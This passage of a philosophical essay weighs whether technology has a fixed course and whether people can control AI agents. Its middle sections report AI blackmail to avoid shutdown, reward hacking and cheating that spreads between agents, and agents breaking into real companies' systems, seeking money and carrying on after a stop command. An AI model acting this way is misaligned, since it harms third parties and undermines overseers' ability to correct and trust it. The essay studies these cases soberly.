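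Drago also objects that the claim is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues concede that people have restrained nuclear power and human cloning, but they say that nuclear power had good substitutes and that the benefits of cloning would take decades to arrive. Their claim then covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago says they seem to judge a technology's advantages by whether people went ahead with it, in which case no example could count against them. This is fair criticism of the essay as it stands, but Barnett and colleagues could fix the problem by naming the technologies and the dates in advance. For AI, they have named the technology but not the date. They predict machines that replace nearly all human labour, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present, while a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in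 the room.

Drago also argues, less convincingly, that people who really thought their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it. But Barnett and colleagues say that people can still choose whether to hasten automation, and someone who is sure that a bridge will be finished may still want it finished sooner. Drago is more persuasive when he argues that the choice of what to hasten matters a great deal. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy long before it could compete with coal, and now it can. The donors who started OpenAI did not expect a return, and most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed, yet its release set off the present investment boom. That boom is a fair example of Winner's drift, but it also suggests that a few people's decisions can move a technology forward by years. This counts against the view that the order in which technologies arrive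 is fixed in detail.

Ilija Lichkovski objects that history is too sensitive to single events to have a fixed course. According to a colleague's summary in *Human agency at stake*, he thinks that influence on history follows a power law, with a few events and people having far more influence than all the others, and that paths of technological development diverge instead of converging. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had reported one and his superiors had believed him, they might have started a nuclear war.

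A nuclear war would have interrupted the development of almost everything, so the Petrov case counts against the claim that people will certainly build whatever they can. It doesn't count against the claim that technologies develop in a fixed order, because survivors starting again would still have needed lenses before telescopes. A process can also be sensitive to small events and still be predictable in some ways. We can predict that July in London will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July.

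Lichkovski's example of movable type is relevant to the claim that technology dictates social change, because the same invention had very different results in different societies. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect in China because they had to make type for thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a small alphabet. A determinist could reply that a script is a technology too, but then the outcome depends on a combination of technologies that no inventor of movable type controlled.

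*Water Above the Ocean* accepts the label of technological determinism but rejects the Mechanize essay's conclusion. It argues that technology does shape societies. Rice farmers have to share irrigation and agree on when to drain their fields, while a family can grow wheat by itself. Farming with a plough rewards physical strength much more than farming with a hoe, which tends to make societies more patriarchal. But these are tendencies, and some people, such as the Amish, have resisted them for a very long time. The paper also responds to the stream metaphor by pointing out that much of the world's water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers rather than at the bottom of a valley.

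Even when an outcome is nearly certain, people may care more about how it happens. The same author thinks that Britain was bound to lose its empire. Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if full automation is inevitable, it could come quickly or slowly, and countries could be prepared for it or not.

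### How the bicycle got its shape

The case against a fixed path looks strongest in detailed studies of individual technologies. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out the approach sociologists now call the social construction of technology, using the bicycle as their main example of an artifact.

Pinch and Bijker think hindsight shapes the usual story of the bicycle, in which it improved step by step from the wooden boneshaker to the high-wheeled penny-farthing and then to the modern "safety" bicycle. In the 1880s many designs were serious rivals, including modified high-wheelers such as the Facile of 1879. The usual story treats these high-wheelers as amusing oddities, though some sold commercially, and gives an important place to Lawson's Bicyclette, which was a commercial failure.

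To explain why one design won, Pinch and Bijker ask who cared about bicycles and what each group wanted from them. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* divides their method into three stages. The researcher first shows that people understood the artifact in several ways, then finds out how the disagreement ended, which is called closure, and finally connects closure with the wider society.

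According to Pinch and Bijker, something counts as a problem with an artifact only when it is a problem for some group, so people concerned with the penny-farthing did not all want the same improvements. Its riders were "young men of means and nerve" who used it mainly for sport and hardly saw the high seat as a fault. Women were not supposed to ride it at all. In 1885 a magazine told one young lady that cycling was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people who hated bicycles threw stones at cyclists or pushed sticks into their wheels.

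The air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement could end, as summarised in *The Social Construction*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. John Dunlop thought the tyre was the best cure for vibration, but most people found it ugly and impractical, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. Air tyres then turned out to make bicycles faster, so the sporting cyclists adopted them for speed, a problem Dunlop had not been trying to solve. By the end of the century, people took air tyres and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

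A determinist will say that this proves the opposite, because air tyres are faster and so were going to win as soon as anybody raced on them. Pinch and Bijker could answer that speed settled the matter only because racing cyclists had so much influence. Both points seem right. Air tyres won races because of their physical properties, but it was people who decided that race results should count. The history does refute the idea that engineers simply moved from each design to the next best one. It doesn't show that the bicycle could have ended up in any form, and it is hard to imagine the penny-farthing as the main commuter bicycle in any country today.

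Social constructionism also does little to show whether technology dictates social change. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, Winner complained that social constructionists pay almost no attention to how a technology affects people once it has prevailed. They can explain why the safety bicycle replaced earlier designs without asking how it changed the lives of the women who rode it.

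### Scale, and a path without an aim

Dafoe thinks constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they consider. Within one industry over a few years, the outcome often seems open, and particular groups clearly affect it. Across continents and centuries, the differences matter less and technology seems closer to following a set path. A cyclist in London in 1885 could see a real contest between designs, but most bicycles in the world now have two wheels of similar size, a chain and air tyres. Dafoe attributes this convergence to economic and military competition, which gradually removes the alternatives.

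However, a broad view of history can mislead, because the more coarsely someone describes history, the more alike its different branches seem. "Writing" covers both marks on clay in Mesopotamia and marks on bark paper in Mesoamerica. "Roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" may well describe almost any history in which people keep inventing things, but a description that broad is of very little help with the particular things people want to know. A worker can learn almost nothing about next year's wages from a forecast that machines will eventually do most jobs.

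The past may also be a poor guide if people become better at acting together. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the Mechanize essay ignores this possibility. Humanity does not yet coordinate very well, but Kulveit thinks that the trend is towards more deliberate action at large scales, and that a civilisation capable of it could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. If so, the regularities that Barnett and colleagues describe would partly result from how badly people have cooperated so far.

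Even if they are right about the general path, that would not mean that technology has a purpose, and their own comparison with the evolution of the eye helps to show why. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes the octopus, separately evolved camera-like eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that evolution clearly has more than one way to succeed, since spiders have eight eyes and humans can't fly. But even where evolution did converge, it did so because animals that saw a little better tended to leave more offspring and because light behaves the same way for a fish and an octopus, not because anything was aiming at a camera-like eye. Similarly, anyone with a good map can predict where a stream will go, although the stream has no purpose.

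Premise 1 therefore combines two claims, only one of which is easy to defend. Nothing in this dispute suggests that technology as a whole has aims, but it is less clear whether it has a direction that would hold regardless of what people wanted. The evidence supports such a direction only in broad outline, and almost all of it comes from societies that could not stop their rivals from going ahead. The absence of aims should not reassure defenders of human control much, because something without aims, such as a flood, can still be beyond human control.

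Technology also differs from water because the people who develop and use it have aims and look for ways around obstacles. In the early nineteenth century Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs to Europe and the United States anyway. The designs spread because the smugglers and their customers were determined to get around the ban, though to an official in London the machines themselves might have seemed determined to spread.

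## Whether AI systems have aims of their own

Although nobody thinks the smuggled machines wanted to reach Europe, people readily say that a chess program wants to win or that an AI agent is trying to fix a website, and this helps them predict what the software will do. If some AI systems do have aims, including aims that nobody gave them, premise 1 is false for those systems even if technology as a whole has no aims. Whether any do depends partly on what counts as having an aim.

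### Functions, ascribed goals and represented goals

A machine's function is what its designer made it to do. Even a broken corkscrew has a function, so knowing that a thing has one doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave.

People can also ascribe a goal to a machine because this helps them predict what it will do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. It involves treating the machine as a rational agent, working out what such an agent would believe and want in its position, and expecting the machine to act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a thing's behavior from the laws of physics or from its design. People rely on design when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set.

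Finally, a system may represent a goal internally, meaning that some part of the system stands for a result and the system uses that part to choose between actions.

A thermostat's function is to keep a room at a set temperature. We can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room warm and believes the room is cold, but we can predict it just as well by knowing that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. Dennett called a thermostat a very simple believer because he saw no sharp line between it and more complicated cases. The position of its dial represents a temperature, in a way. But the thermostat can reach that temperature only by running the boiler, so if someone leaves a window open in January, it will run the boiler all night because it can't shut the window.

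The intentional stance is much more useful with a chess program. Even its programmers can't follow the millions of positions it examines, yet anyone who knows the game can predict that it will take an undefended queen. A traditional program also represents a goal, since its programmers wrote a formula for scoring positions and it searches for moves that lead to high scores. Dennett noticed that such a program can also have a goal that appears nowhere in its code. He had heard a programmer complain that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". That was useful for an opponent to know, but the habit came from many other rules working together. Even so, a chess program does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off, because it considers only moves on the board.

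A language-model agent considers a much wider range of actions. Its maker gives it a broad function, such as being a helpful assistant, and a user adds a written goal. Treating the agent as having that goal predicts its behaviour fairly well. For example, if its first repair to a program fails, it will probably try another. The written instruction represents the goal, and the model rereads it at each step. It is harder to tell whether the network also represents aims that no instruction mentions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into sentences, but warned that the tools sometimes make things up.

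Dennett thought that if ascribing a goal to a system reliably predicts what it does, there is no further fact about whether the goal is real. Other philosophers think that having a goal requires more, such as consciousness. People can assess human control without settling this dispute, because an agent that works steadily towards a goal will affect the people around it whether or not it feels anything.

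### From a score to an aim

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning about machines' aims in a 1960 article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that learning machines can exceed their designers' abilities and may act too fast for anyone to step in, so people should be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". For example, a machine might learn to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

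Wiener wrote as if someone puts the purpose into a machine, but the developers of current AI systems do so only indirectly, by choosing a score. Suppose a company wants a model that repairs software. It cannot directly measure whether a program works as its users need, so it writes automatic tests and rewards every attempt that passes them. Most passing attempts are real repairs, but some tests have gaps, and occasionally the model passes with code that produces the expected answers without fixing anything. Training strengthens whatever scores well, including this behaviour, which the company did not intend.

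Training can quickly make a rare habit common, even when nobody wants it to. For example, a model might start out cheating in 2 percent of its attempts, with cheating always passing and honest attempts passing 40 percent of the time. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 per round. They start at 2 to 98, or about 1 to 49. After five rounds they have grown by a factor of 2.5⁵, or about 98, to roughly 2 to 1, so the model cheats in about two thirds of its attempts. Real training is messier, and honest attempts usually get better as it goes on, which slows the growth of cheating.

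*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". A model might learn only a trick that works on one badly written test, which would hardly count as an aim. Or it might learn to look for whatever will pass the checks, and it could carry that tendency into tasks its developers didn't anticipate.

Some evidence suggests that the habit can spread like this. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that this version carried out the simulated attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. The researchers chose the flawed training tasks, but those tasks did not include an attack on Hugging Face.

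A system can also learn the wrong aim even when it is scored correctly. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an early example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. Getting the coin and running to the end had earned identical scores in every training level, so training did not favour the goal the developers intended.

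Goal misgeneralisation differs from an ordinary malfunction because the agent still acts skilfully. A malfunction would more likely have sent the character into a pit. Assuming that the agent wanted to reach the end of the level would predict its behaviour better than assuming that it wanted the coin. But the agent may have had no internal representation of the end of the level, only a strong habit of moving right.

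### Means that serve almost any goal

A system that can plan may also adopt aims because they help it achieve the goal it already has. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. A capable enough planner would have reason to do both, even without fear of death or greed, because it can't win games while switched off and would win more with more computing power.

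The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument under the name instrumental convergence. He argued that many different final goals share the same means, including self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. If so, even a machine with a harmless goal might compete with people for whatever helps it reach that goal. In 2014 Bostrom concluded that building a superintelligent machine would by default result in a catastrophe for humanity.

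Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to check how far this follows. He imagined a perfectly rational agent whose basic desires are picked at random, and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. He found some biases toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, and give it more choices later.

Two small calculations show where such biases come from. Suppose an agent assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1 and has three options. Two each lead to one certain outcome, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, which tends to fall near the middle, so it is the best option in only 7/24 of cases (29 percent) instead of a third. Now suppose one option leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose among three others. The agent's favourite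 of the four outcomes is among those three in three cases out of four.

Gallow found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. If desires can be about anything, an agent may want a world in which it owns nothing. A defender of Bostrom could still argue that the bias towards keeping choices open would lead a machine to avoid being switched off, since it would then have no choices. But a tendency that holds for most random desires may not hold for those of a particular machine.

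Other philosophers question different steps of the argument. Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He considers two kinds of account, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of the conclusion. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Roughly, an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it can't be failing to pursue it. This is compatible with Gallow's finding, since rational agents might usually keep their goals even if rationality doesn't require it.

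All of this concerns idealised agents, and developers do not pick a system's desires at random. Companies train agents on long, difficult tasks. Persisting and gaining access to more computers often help with these tasks, so training may encourage both much more than random desires would. Companies can also train agents to stop when told to. Researchers can't use decision theory to determine which kind of training has had more effect on a given model, so they have to observe what the model does.

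### What current agents do

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model works for a fictional company and has a strong goal written into its instructions. It then learns that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", which is the inference that Omohundro predicted.

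Kutasov and colleagues have a different explanation. They think Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations and gave the model little guidance on how to act as an agent. In their view, it therefore relied on the text from which it had first learned language, including science fiction in which AIs misbehave, and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

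On this account, the model was playing a role and had no lasting desire to survive. But the target of a real blackmail attempt would not care much about the difference, and nobody at Anthropic had chosen the role.

The experiments also show that developers can greatly reduce such behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very like those in the tests, but its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The team got the same improvement with far less text by training the model to advise users about the users' own ethical dilemmas. Training on scenarios close to a test can also prevent misconduct in that test without preventing it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the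 blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

Tests in fictional settings do not settle what agents do in the real world. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise that required it to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and then entered a real company's database. At one point it needed a phone number to open an account and looked for money to buy one. Nobody had told it to seek money. It did so to complete an assigned task, as the theory of instrumental goals would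 predict, though on a very small scale.

During the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but it seems to have carried on largely because it had already started. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model one piece of evidence at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model had clearly made that judgment at only about 1 percent of its steps during the incident. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with a reminder to leave alone any system that the task had not named. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns after reading it.

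Other details count against the models having a fixed determination to succeed. When the researchers explicitly told Mythos 5 that it was on the public internet, it never made the upload by the original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It kept engaging with the target in 69 percent of replays, but in only 23 percent when the site displayed a notice barring access, and in none when the model's operator forbade it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own exercise impossible and tried to abandon it. The stop command did not work, so the model carried on and broke into another organisation's machine, but it tried to give up seven more times.

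Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to evade oversight. It was investigating its own products, and the outside evaluator METR has agreed to examine the same incidents independently. Anthropic did report unflattering results, though. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, and every model that did severe harm had written, correctly, that its surroundings were at least partly fake. The rates are therefore better evidence of differences between the models than of how often any of them would do harm in ordinary use.

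Anthropic could not trace the recklessness to a single cause. Some training tasks had no legitimate solution, and in these the model sometimes guessed passwords or invented data and justified it by saying the website was a mock-up. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Employees found the version without those tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released that one, a choice it now considers a mistake. People made every decision in this history without deciding to make the model reckless.

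Agents from more than one company cheat, and they do so outside security exercises too. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

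Such figures depend on how testers recognise cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a language model read the record of each run, and treats its counts as minimums because the model can miss cases. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. But no plausible measurement error would explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. The gap suggests that making agents capable does not inevitably make them cheat, and that developers have a lot of influence over how often they do.

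Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. They had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, so they were arguably following instructions. The later cheating is harder to explain that way. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When such agents moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen a cheat.

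### Aims with a human origin

A defender of premise 1 can accept these findings and reply that the aims still came from people. Someone wrote the exercise that Mythos 5 was trying to solve, someone chose the scores for its training, and human novelists invented the scheming computers that Claude may have imitated. On this view, an AI system's aims come from human ones, much as a road sign gets its meaning from the people who put it up.

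The aims did come from people, as the reply says, but an aim can have a human origin and still be one that no human holds. Langosco and colleagues wanted their agent to collect coins, but it ran past them. Similarly, if a manager tells an employee to raise sales and the employee starts bribing customers, the bribery can be traced to the manager's instruction, but the manager may be horrified by it.

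In a thought experiment about derived aims, Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and spends the years until then frozen inside a robot built to find energy and keep its passenger safe. Over four hundred years, the robot would have to make plans that its designer never foresaw, and some of them might go against the passenger's interests. Dennett argued that if the robot's aims are only the passenger's at second hand, then human aims are second-hand too, since natural selection shaped people as vehicles for their genes. Most people still think their aims are their own, and many use contraception, which limits the spread of their genes.

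The comparison with evolution also helps the defenders in one respect. Unlike genes, developers have wishes and can inspect and retrain a model, and Mythos 5.1 did much less harm than Mythos 5 in the same simulated exercise. If people can find and remove an aim, it is compatible with human control, even if the aim is the model's own.

Current agents do change their methods when something blocks them, but that alone does not refute premise 1. The ends that nobody gave them have mostly been steps towards an assigned task, such as getting a phone number, and the agents in the published incidents usually dropped them when someone plainly told them to stop. The tendency to satisfy the checker instead of the user comes closer to an aim of the system's own, because it appears across many tasks and training can strengthen it unintentionally. So premise 1 still holds if "aims of its own" means lasting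 ambitions unrelated to any task. It is already doubtful if the phrase means ends that no human holds, and such ends are enough to make control harder. A company can look up a goal it wrote into a model's instructions, but it has to discover an aim that nobody wrote, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how reckless Mythos 5 could be.

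## Whether a human decision amounts to control

Human decisions lay behind the whole Mythos 5 incident, but premise 2 is true only if such decisions also determine what the AI does. That depends on the kind of decision, because people can make a decision without knowing what it commits them to, as when they sign a contract without reading it.

### What a decision needs

Suppose software recommends which families should lose a housing benefit, and an official must approve each recommendation. To control the outcome, the official needs to know what she is approving, including roughly why the software picked each family. She needs time to read the file, and she must be free to refuse, which she isn't if her manager punishes every refusal. She or someone else must also be able to reverse a mistake before the family loses its home.

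People can know more or less about what a decision will do, and can be more or less able to undo it. More of one can partly make up for less of the other. Wikipedia lets strangers edit its articles because anyone can restore an earlier version. Nobody can call back a bullet, so whoever fires it needs to know much more beforehand.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) address the same question about weapons that select their own targets. They argue that control requires more than having a human "in the loop". A soldier who presses a button "in a reflex when a light goes on" contributes to an attack without controlling it. They propose two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

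A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, and would still do so if these were different. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave the right answers but did not meet the tracking condition, because it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

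Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one person who helped design or use the system and understood it well enough to answer for it. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink.

The drunk driver also shows why tracing alone is not control. A court can trace the crash to him, but he wasn't in control of the car when it happened. Tracking comes closer to control in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Antilock brakes, for example, act faster than any driver could but still do what the driver wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore think people can keep control of highly autonomous systems, which should encourage defenders of premise 2.

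It is hard to find out whether a system tracks people's reasons, because this depends on what it would do in untested situations. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to leave other systems alone worked much less well after three more turns. The condition also does not specify whose reasons count. A system can meet it by following its designers or a legislature instead of its user, and those people may have bad goals.

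### Ellul's recording device

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that people in a technological society have real alternatives. In a passage that Winner quotes in *Autonomous Technology*, Ellul argued that a person comparing techniques can decide only for the most efficient one. "But this is not choice", he said, since a machine could do the same. He wrote that the person had become "a device for recording effects and results".

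A person who takes the most efficient option can still be making a choice. A doctor who prescribes the drug that cures the most patients is choosing, because she would prescribe another if she learned that her patient was allergic to the first. Her decision is predictable because she responds to reasons. People also have to choose what the efficient option should achieve. The quickest route to work may not be the cheapest or the prettiest, and the commuter decides which of these matters.

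Ellul's argument is stronger when someone else has already decided how success is measured. Winner's example is the computer-scored college entrance test, which could assess only what a student could mark in pencil squares. This gave teachers good reason to neglect writing, and an official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warning that schools would not value writing unless the tests required it. A teacher who chose the most effective way to raise scores was making a decision, but was not deciding the purpose of education.

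People also refuse efficient-looking advice more often than Ellul's account implies. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes American judges who receive a computed estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In several jurisdictions, judges frequently override recommendations to release people, so they clearly do more than record the computed result. But they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so their freedom to disagree has not made the results fairer.

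### Two hundred and forty actions out of ten thousand

A person overseeing AI agents may be unable to review most of their actions, whereas a judge sees every case. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and an employee spends two minutes reviewing each one, she can review 240 in eight hours, or 2.4 percent. Reviewing them all would take 42 people, and the agents might then no longer save the company any money.

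If she picks her 240 actions at random, she can learn a lot about common faults. Suppose 1 percent of the day's 10,000 actions, or 100, are harmful. The chance that her sample contains none of them is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9 percent, so she will probably notice the problem on the first day, and the company can then correct all its agents at once. But about 98 of that day's 100 harmful actions will have gone through unreviewed. If only one of the 10,000 actions is harmful, she has a 2.4 percent chance of seeing it.

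Sampling is also a slow way to show that serious faults are rare. If a fraction q of actions are faulty, the chance that n random checks all find no fault is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent when n is 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, therefore takes q as the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable, and recommends roughly 3/q clean audits before anyone claims that a kind of task needs no review. If the company can accept one fault in 10,000, that means 30,000 clean audits, or 125 days' work for the reviewer. By then the company may have moved to a new model and have to start again.

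Alarms can direct her attention better. Suppose that 10 of the day's actions are harmful, and that a program flags nine of them along with 2 percent of the harmless ones. She can check the resulting 209 or so flags in seven hours. She sees nine harmful actions that day, whereas a random sample would have shown her about one every four days. But roughly 96 percent of the flags are false, so she may well start to dismiss flags. She will also probably never hear about the tenth harmful action.

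Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. When researchers checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Because doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, they hadn't recognised how bad the program was.

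People may also be less careful when an AI flags nothing. In a small study that Sánchez cites, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they typically caught 71 percent without the prompts but only 39 percent with them.

Machine assistance can still be worthwhile. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also covered by Sánchez, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, a possible sign of careless reading, were no more common. But the task was narrow, and the researchers could count what the readers had missed, which few companies can do for their agents.

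An alarm also doesn't help if the reviewer has no time to act on it. Airline pilots can override their collision-avoidance systems, but they normally defer to them in a split-second emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place much of the pilot's control in her duty to check before the flight that the system will let her do what she ought to do. Similarly, a company can require its AI agents to wait for approval before they delete a database or publish software, and let them carry on with actions that are easy to undo. This gives the reviewer time, but someone has to predict which actions will be dangerous.

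### Over-trust

A reviewer with plenty of time may not use it if she thinks the machine is nearly always right. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice, because systems in clinical use make far fewer mistakes and no patient's treatment depended on the readings.

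In another experiment, the same bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Training may not be enough to protect them from bad advice. Among 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

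A simulation in *Counting the Bandages* suggests that reviewers' effort matters more than their ability. When the simulated reviewers believed that 3 percent of the drafts were wrong, but 30 percent actually were, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. Whenever they looked at a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. If people behave similarly, an employer could improve oversight cheaply by measuring the machine's error rate and telling the reviewers what it is.

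Lawmakers tend to assume that reviewers will do their job. Green examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does, but an agency can often get around these restrictions by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's decision. Another 14 emphasise that officials may use their own judgement. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term.

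Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Judges override algorithms too readily, while police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. In both cases the officials had trouble telling good advice from bad. There are exceptions, and Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Most of this research concerns risk scores and image matching, and it doesn't show that decisions would be better with nobody checking them. Green would keep the human but make agencies show that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they use the algorithm.

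### Handing over the decision

A person asking a chatbot for advice seems to have everything the benefits official needs. He can read the answer, think about it for as long as he likes, and choose to ignore it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where people still gave up their own judgement. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

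In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and gave instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". The users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged, and some later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These users had stopped deciding what to tell their partners, even though they chose to send every message.

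Such cases are rare. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018 percent. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

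Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The true rates of harm may be higher, because transcripts don't show what users did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated conversations with at least a moderate risk more favourably than average. This weakens the expectation that people will object when they lose control, though the ratings may partly reflect a real wish to let someone else decide, as when people defer to doctors, often sensibly.

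### Skill

Sharma and colleagues point out that people can lose a skill without losing any control. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. The loss matters more when she needs the skill to notice that the GPS is wrong.

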